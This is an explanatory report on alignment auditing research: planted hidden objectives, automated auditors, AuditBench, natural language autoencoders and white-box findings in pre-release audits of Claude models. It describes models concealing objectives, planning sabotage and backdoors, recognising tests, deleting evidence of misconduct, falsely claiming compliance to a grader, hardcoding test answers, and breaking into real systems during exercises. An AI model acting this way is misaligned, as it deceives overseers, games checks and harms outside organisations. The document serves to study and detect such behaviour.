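Outsiders could not examine Anthropic's model because the company did not release its weights. In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a version built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, together with the training data. They used the same invented documents but simplified the next stage. For each question, they collected several answers, counted the errors each exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers that exploited the most errors to those that exploited the fewest. They trained it on 46 errors and held out five. They used one more, the penalty for admitting flaws in training, as the basis of the concealment stage.

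The new model exploited the held-out errors as well as the others. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained only on high-scoring answers, the model exploited the 46 errors more often than before, but the held-out ones less often. Without the held-out test, researchers could therefore mistake a model with dozens of odd habits for one with a hidden objective, and then score auditors against the wrong answer.

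The Llama model did worse on errors that first appeared in a prompt. It favoured preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more than those attributed to people, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. Its objective may be less general than Haiku's.

However, this model concealed its objective better than Haiku did. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 100 automated interrogations of three turns each. After the concealment training, confessions fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator was given the errors or could write the start of the model's answers. Simulating the user and using third-person narration had both worked on Haiku but failed almost completely on this model. Their earlier success therefore depended on gaps in Haiku's concealment training, and an auditor can't count on finding the same gaps in other models.

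Sparse autoencoders gave a more hopeful result. Sheshadri and colleagues used one that the company Goodfire had already trained on ordinary Llama, without the invented documents. They added up each feature's activity on the assistant's marker and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active whenever the model exploited an error, for instance by adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that described those errors. Training seems to have linked these very different behaviours to a common internal signal.

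In the original Llama, though, the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific writing, including chemistry. An auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have moved on to another feature. Sheshadri and colleagues recognised it because they knew all the errors. They also ran no blind game, so they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

A small follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, looked for features that separate answers in which the model hides its objective from answers in which it admits it. Forty-three remained significant after a strict correction for the number of features tested. The pattern also appeared in a separate release of the data when the analysis covered only the assistant's responses, but it disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations. Some of the features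 came from the training, while others reflected language patterns already in the base model. A detector built on this second group might partly detect evasive writing, which a model without a hidden objective could also produce.

### What the exercise did for the two teams

Alignment and interpretability researchers had mostly worked to different standards of success. In the game, they answered the same questions, and the people who had planted the flaw graded all the answers. An explanation of how the model represents recipes would have earned no credit unless it led to the reward-model errors.

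The shared problem also let researchers compare how well semantic search and sparse autoencoders found the same documents. Semantic search, which takes fewer resources, did equally well from one starting point and failed from another. This comparison is more useful to someone planning an audit than two separate papers in which each method succeeds on a task its authors chose.

In the discussion with Marks, a Google DeepMind researcher said the exercise had partly inspired an interest in testing interpretability on debugging problems.

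People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, and a company would struggle to recruit enough experts for reliable statistics, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Automated auditors can replay the same game many times, which is one reason Anthropic began to build them.

Anthropic has since used the format to test its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so this was a basic check. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who plays a similar role in real audits correctly classified all five models within the two hours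 allowed.

The auditor's own summary and scores clearly exposed only one of the saboteurs. The other two saboteurs' transcripts contained obvious sabotage and even statements of intent, but averaging over thousands of sessions hid this evidence among more ordinary misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts one at a time. After the game, Treutlein and colleagues also tried a technique from the 2025 exercise. They took one saboteur out of its assistant role and gave it the opening words "The next time I'm deployed". The model continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors, which the audit had missed.

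## Automated auditors and what interpretability tools add

Four months after publishing the 2025 exercise, Anthropic's Alignment Science and Interpretability teams gave the auditors' job to AI agents. An agent can repeat the same audit, so researchers can compare how often it succeeds with and without a particular tool.

### The three agents of 2025

Anthropic built an agent for each of three jobs in an audit and tested all three on models with planted flaws.

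The investigator does open-ended work. It talks to the target model, searches the training data, uses interpretability tools and follows up anything odd. In one run, it used the tools to find signs that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. On the original game, it found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

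The evaluation agent starts from a behaviour that a researcher names, such as sycophancy, and writes a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations at once and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also flagged many other transcripts, and a person had to read them all to pick out the real problems.

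The investigator scored lowest partly because nobody told it what to look for. But 42% may overstate how well it would do on a new problem, because the researchers had also used the original game to develop the agent. The game has only one flawed model, so a tool that happened to suit that model would look good in every run.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for agents to audit, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every answer, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

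The researchers made four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Before the concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The milder concealment training gave the models evasive answers to copy, and the stronger version also penalised confessions.

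The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had an extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous, because in a real audit someone would still have to check which of the ten possible flaws existed. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every target model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

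| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many opening passages, and the target continues them outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper model sets up many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model writes many questions along with the first words of the answers | 51.6% |
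| None | The agent only chats | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads the results of conversations run by Petri, an open-source auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. With scaffolding, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together. Scaffolding added roughly 17 to 23 percentage points to techniques that had been no better than ordinary chat.

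White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with milder concealment training. On these, the five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger concealment training, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained models. The best white-box tools were activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and a form of steering meant to encourage confessions.

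The top tool's lead also depends on how the researchers planted the flaws. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The document-trained models learned their flaws from documents, so it is unsurprising that asking them to continue a text exposed those flaws. A flaw that came from a badly designed reward might not show up this way.

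The hardest group to audit was the conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The ranking in the table therefore mostly reflects results on easier models.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and had a model that knew the hidden behaviour judge whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the investigator find the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

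One problem is that agents make too little use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without a helper, it never called the tool. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. This explains much of the value of scaffolding, which does the repetitive work for the agent.

Noise was also a problem, because models under honesty steering often admitted to misconduct they were not trained for, and the agent then wasted time investigating it. Petri's summaries drew the agent's attention to some behaviours and away from others. With them, the agent's success at identifying a model that defers to users rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but its success with a model that has strong views about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. The agent also asked the target only about a third as many questions when it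 used the summaries.

The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The judge in the test without the investigator had an easier task, because it had been given the answer and only had to recognise a clue.

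A more capable investigator would probably close part of this gap. But a tool that passes an interpretability team's own tests may still not help auditors, so the team has to measure whether auditors reach correct conclusions more often with it.

### How natural language autoencoders work

The sparse autoencoder gave the agent lists of features to interpret. A natural language autoencoder gives it a description in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, which Anthropic had already used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It works as follows:

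1. Researchers run text through the target model and record the activation h at one token and one layer.
2. A copy of the target, called the verbalizer, receives h in place of one word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an estimate of h.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the estimate closer to the original.

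If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training minimises

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ], with z sampled from V(h).

The double bars mean that the error is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the two lists. E denotes the average over many activations and descriptions. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but if one had only two, 0.6 and 0.8, and the estimate was 0.5 and 0.7, the error would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

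The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original activation as the target. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

The researchers measure progress by comparing L with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the autoencoder does no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

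The objective does not require the description to be readable or true. In early runs, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point.

The method takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every token it explains. Applying it to every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which passages to examine.

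### Winning without the training data

All three winning teams in the 2025 exercise relied on the target's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same flawed version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to test whether an agent could win without that data. They trained their natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that included none of the invented documents about reward models.

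Anthropic reports that an agent found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the target's activations, and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that connected it to reward models.

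This is the best evidence so far that an internal tool can find something that black-box methods mostly miss. A single audit gets the correct answer only 12% of the time, but if runs were independent, there would be about a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 20 runs.

Two features of the test probably helped the autoencoder. The flawed model had been trained on invented documents that described the flaw, and the verbalizer began as a copy of that model. The verbalizer had therefore already learned from the documents, even though its own training text left them out. It would not have this advantage if no document described the flaw.

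The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained an autoencoder at a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. Someone auditing a new model would not know in advance which layer to read.

When the agent could search the pretraining data, which contained the documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. The agent was less successful when it also had the later training data, because it assumed the problem had started there and mostly searched in the wrong place. The autoencoder helped in that case. It did not help the agent find significantly more quirks in any set-up, so it contributed by explaining the quirks the agent had already found.

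### Fluent descriptions that are false

The verbalizer's descriptions can contain fabricated claims. It described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They advise auditors to look for repeated themes and to confirm findings by other means.

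Training doesn't reliably remove the false claims, because a false claim can still help the reconstructor. For example, an explanation that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text concerns Korean history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that successful reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to regenerate the activation. It also found, in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth, that verbalizers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

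Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But a false statement stays false when paraphrased, so these tests could miss a code made of ordinary false sentences.

A better reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee a more truthful description. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims increased as reconstruction improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an independently developed version whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7%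 of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Further training can partly remedy this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss elsewhere, but when they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judging model could also check only claims about the text. The claims auditors care about most, such as that a model was trying to avoid detection, have no passage to be checked against.

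### When internal tools beat behavioural ones

Interpretability tools should help most when a model has information that it can't or won't report and that an auditor can't easily work out from the text. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. The model usually did better when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text, so the activations contained information that the model did not use when asked directly.

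But the advantage depends on which model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on these questions from the text alone than Qwen did with the descriptions. A strong auditor may therefore gain little from an interpretability tool when the question is about the text. It may gain more when the question is about a model's hidden motives, because the transcript may contain no clue to them.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They looked for surprising answers in ordinary use, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. For example, Google's open model Gemma misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

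An agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The result held with predictors from three companies and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they described the first as causing the second for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

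These tools therefore seem better for finding what to investigate than for establishing causes. Editing the prompt and running the model again shows directly what causes a behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at about one or two dollars. Behavioural experiments are the sensible starting point when an auditor has already seen the odd behaviour and can repeat it. Interpretability tools are more useful when a model behaves well but its reasons are in doubt, or when many odd behaviours may share one hidden cause.

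Tools that work on a model's internals also depend on the right input. In AuditBench, none of them helped the agent discover the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. Several read activations only on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered the flattery. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the target model writes as the user, exposed the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. It worked because the target often wrote as a user who worked at Anthropic.

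### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model further on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models made this way. If researchers subtract the original model's activations from those of the altered one, the difference often reveals the subject of the extra training, even when the models are processing unrelated text. A flaw that develops gradually over a long training run may leave no such obvious trace.

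Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects how easily interpretability tools find a planted quirk. They used seven methods to train small models to have three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk about equally often, but the tools still found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others. Quirks that a model had picked up by imitating another model's answers were generally the hardest to find. Among the other methods, the quirk was often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed the relevant data into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise.

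This suggests that planted flaws make interpretability tools look better than they are. However, planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make the tools look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 released models with planted quirks. The logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations into likely next words, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Its poor results in AuditBench might therefore partly reflect damage to the target models.

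The first version of AuditBench had a problem of this kind. Because of a data error, many of the models with stronger concealment training learned to continue past the end of their answers and invent the user's reply. The worst model did this in 66.3% of responses on a targeted test. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

Karvonen and colleagues used no planted flaws, but the models in their study were not trying to hide anything. The most important flaws for a pre-release audit to find are both natural and hidden, and neither this kind of test nor tests with planted flaws cover them.

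## Interpretability in the pre-release testing of real models

Auditors of a model meant for release have no list of known flaws to check their findings against. If they find a suspicious internal signal, they have to check it another way, such as by changing the signal and watching what the model does, or by looking for a cause in the training data. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, in what it believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release.

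### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sonnet 4.5 did well on behavioural tests of alignment, but it often remarked that the scenario looked like a test, and these remarks became more common during training. Models rarely do anything harmful after such a remark. Evaluators could throw out those transcripts and score the rest, but the score would be reliable only if the model always stated when it recognised a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* explains that researchers therefore looked for unstated recognition and tried to measure its effect.

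They first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early post-training snapshot with the finished model. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most on scenarios that tempted the model into misconduct. One responded to false statements and invented terms, and another to boilerplate and nonsense. Features barely changed on ordinary documents. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing could not explain the increase.

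They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers changed the scores with this formula:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to −1 gives Sonnet 4. If a token scores 2 in Sonnet 4 and 3 in Sonnet 4.5, setting α to 1 raises its score to 4. The amplified model mentioned testing earlier and more often than Sonnet 4.5, and in one example it mentioned testing when Sonnet 4.5 had not.

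#### Suppressing the recognition

To test whether recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers picked 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. They computed the other four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, choosing the strength by hand so that the effect was large but the text stayed coherent.

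| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | Misconduct, unaltered | Misconduct, recognition suppressed | Misconduct by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but only some of them led to misconduct. Most gave misconduct rates between 0% and 5%, and the highest was 8–9%. As a control, the researchers steered against ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. Mentions of testing fell by less and misconduct stayed at zero, so disturbing the model this strongly does not fully explain the result.

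In one honeypot, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct while a company's logging was switched off. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from representing the exchange as a test, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Since the model had not mentioned a test even without steering, this suggests that it had recognised the test without saying so, and that this recognition contributed to its refusal.

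#### How much recognition explains

The worst honeypot result, 8–9%, is about three quarters of Sonnet 4's rate. If suppression made the model behave as it would in a real situation, recognising the test could explain up to about three quarters of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, and up to roughly a tenth on research sabotage. Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios very similar to the honeypots, which may be why recognition mattered more there. Both fractions are rough, and the first uses the largest effect from 14 attempts.

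Suppression may also do more than remove recognition. When the model deleted the files, it did not reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual for misconduct in such scenarios. The steering might also have damaged its reasoning or weakened something related to ethics. Anthropic thought an effect on ethics was less likely because the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour. Random features are a weak control for this, since few of them would relate to ethics. Steering against features for caution or moral judgement would have been a stronger test.

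The true effect could also be larger than the experiment found, because the scenarios were artificial and a model with one direction suppressed may still recognise a test by other means. The rate of misconduct in real use could therefore be higher than 8–9%.

The researchers looked for the same relationship without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention testing, the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. That snapshot was more sensitive to suppression and in some settings misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's conduct in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

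In longer automated audits, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions. In one session, the model kept a mine running at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning people downstream. Most of the misconduct was this kind of compliance, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded the model of its principles.

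The behavioural results gave another reason to think the improvement was partly real. thezvi's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* argues that the model had also improved on some tests that gave it too little context to tell them from real use.

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment for a later system card, and also monitored features to investigate cases where a model had deceived by omission.

### Claude Opus 4.6

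The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 added natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in sentences. In the clearest case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, early snapshots of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. The descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, as if the model had inferred that Russian was the user's real first language. When the researchers changed the drink to champagne, the model still replied in Russian.

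The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions named the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever named any other foreign language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which a foreign-language prompt had been translated into English but its answer had not. This is unusually good confirmation because anyone with the training data can check those examples without trusting the autoencoder.

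In another case, the auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflicting result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

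They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool call and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model meant to hide the conflict.

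#### Checking unstated awareness

There is no direct way to check whether a model believed it was being tested. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and showed no suspicion in the transcript, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

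Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such readings rose and fell when they should. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and marked the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard, and on seven of those the model never mentioned testing. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met the standard, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the readings in the expected direction.

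These checks make it unlikely that the awareness was just an artefact of the autoencoder, but the percentages are hard to interpret. If the tool wrongly mentioned an evaluation at one token in 1,000, sampling 50 tokens would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. Fifty coding sessions are also too few to estimate the background rate precisely. In the blackmail scenario, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model thinks it is being tested.

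### The system cards of 2026

Before staff could use Claude Mythos Preview in agentic tools, Anthropic held a new 24-hour round of alignment testing. People from alignment, interpretability and security worked together on about 12 assessments, according to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of part of the April 2026 system card. They found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the model's most concerning behaviour, which came to light later. One day of review was therefore not enough, even with the three groups working together.

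The white-box findings about Mythos Preview mostly concerned what happened inside the model as it broke rules. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were often active even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, lists feature labels including "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Overview*, also by hugobowne, reports another analysis, which found that representations of positive emotions made the model act more impulsively.

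A feature with a label like "guilt" could represent the idea of guilt without the model feeling any, so it is easy to read too much into the label. An easier example to assess is one in which Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but used one and added a line of code declaring that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder's output described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone reading the code can see that the declaration was false, but the only evidence of the motive is the autoencoder's output.

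In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, clearer rules would probably help less than they might with a model that did not understand the restriction. Anthropic still judged that, overall, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8.

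Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but Anthropic judged that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The effect on behaviour matters more for a release decision, because a model can recognise every test and still behave as it does in real use.

#### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often voiced suspicion that they were being tested. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledged this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and interpretability.

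The most relevant internal finding came from the white-box review, which linked test awareness to more of the model's choices than in Mythos 5.1. A suppression experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help estimate how much worse the model would have behaved without that awareness, a figure cheema complained was missing. Without that estimate, the increase is a reason to trust the audit less, but it is unclear how much less.

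Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment risk on what has changed since the previous model. In the part that thezvi reviews, some supporting claims weakened because Mythos 5.2 was more capable, including at acting covertly. Anthropic kept its conclusion because it considered the remaining evidence more than sufficient. thezvi mostly agrees, but worries that a company reasoning this way could dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds.

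#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI describes measuring alignment with three sources of evidence, all based on a model's actions and written reasoning. Its comparison of test results with real use directly measures how behaviour differs between the two, but only for situations that have already occurred. Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested to study dangers that have not yet occurred, but this requires more trust in the method.

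Google DeepMind's interpretability staff work on the same problems that Anthropic's audits cover, but their remit doesn't show how much their findings influence the company's decisions on whether to release Gemini models.

### Investigating incidents after the event

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic first thought the models had mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

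That admission makes internal evidence look valuable, because such evidence does not depend on a model's account of itself. Investigators applied natural language autoencoders to the Mythos 5 transcript, in which the model repeatedly called its surroundings simulated. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model said this explicitly, the autoencoders' descriptions of its internal activity suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did.

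They also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The lens registered words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

Both results are weak. "Real" can mean that something works. For example, one description said that a real Stripe payment page had loaded, and a model could represent that while still believing the page was part of an exercise. The 19% would be more informative if the investigators had a comparable figure from an exercise that was actually simulated.

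The autoencoder also produced a stable sign of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 defended its actions as harmless. Anthropic noted that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

In a second model, an internal research system, the investigators found the same sign in 10 of 210 answers where the model carried on. They found no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that its targets were real and stopped. The comparison is sensible, but a sign this rare would be missing from a group of 15 answers about half the time, so its absence is weak evidence unless the comparison group was considerably larger.

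Behavioural experiments provided the stronger evidence. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only 1% of its actions. Investigators then edited the transcript to make the environment look more real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that the environment looked real but usually carried on, and gave up its original plan only after an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet.

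Anthropic described the interpretability results as inconclusive on their own. It trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This preference is slightly awkward after its July mistake, but the resampling experiments tested the model's statements against its actions, so the revised verdict did not depend on assuming those statements were true.

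Anthropic had not warned of misconduct this severe in its pre-release audit. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8, which it had seemed to match in June. The audit had included the internal finding about transgressive actions, but not a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added such scenarios to its standard tests. Running one during the audit would probably have revealed more of the problem than a better reading of the existing transcripts.

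### Whether internal findings change decisions

In most of these cases, the first sign of a problem was the model's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test, Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, and Mythos 5 attacked real systems. A sceptic could argue that interpretability then only illustrated a conclusion people had already reached.

This criticism is fair for some of the evidence. If a model breaks a rule while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" is active, the label makes the incident more vivid, but the release committee would have been worried without it. If the feature had been inactive, few people would have taken that as proof that the model wasn't being manipulative.

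The criticism is less fair in the language-switching case. The autoencoder's finding did not change the judgement that the behaviour was a fault, but it pointed engineers to a cause they could repair. Without it, they might have trained the model to answer in English and left the faulty examples in place.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment could also have undermined the conclusion drawn from the behavioural tests. If suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested had raised misconduct to 40%, Anthropic would have had trouble presenting the clean test results as an improvement over Sonnet 4. Anthropic released the model, but the experiment gave a reason to discount the honeypot scores heavily and the research sabotage scores much less.

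Releases that an interpretability result stopped or delayed are harder to find. Anthropic did withhold the full results of a suite of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because, given the model's awareness of being tested, it did not trust those results to represent real behaviour. But the direct evidence of that awareness was the model's own remarks about being tested, from which Anthropic inferred that unstated awareness was probably high too.

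Natural language autoencoders are expensive to run, so auditors tend to use them on passages that already look suspicious. This limits what interpretability can contribute, because auditors would use the tools less on a model that behaved perfectly in every test, even though its internals might be the only place to find a problem. Examining a random sample of unremarkable transcripts with these tools could reveal problems before anything looks suspicious.

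Using the findings in training brings another risk. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that if developers reward a model for activations that look harmless when decoded, it may learn to satisfy the decoder. Fixing faulty data or a badly designed task avoids this risk because the model gets no reward for how its activations read.

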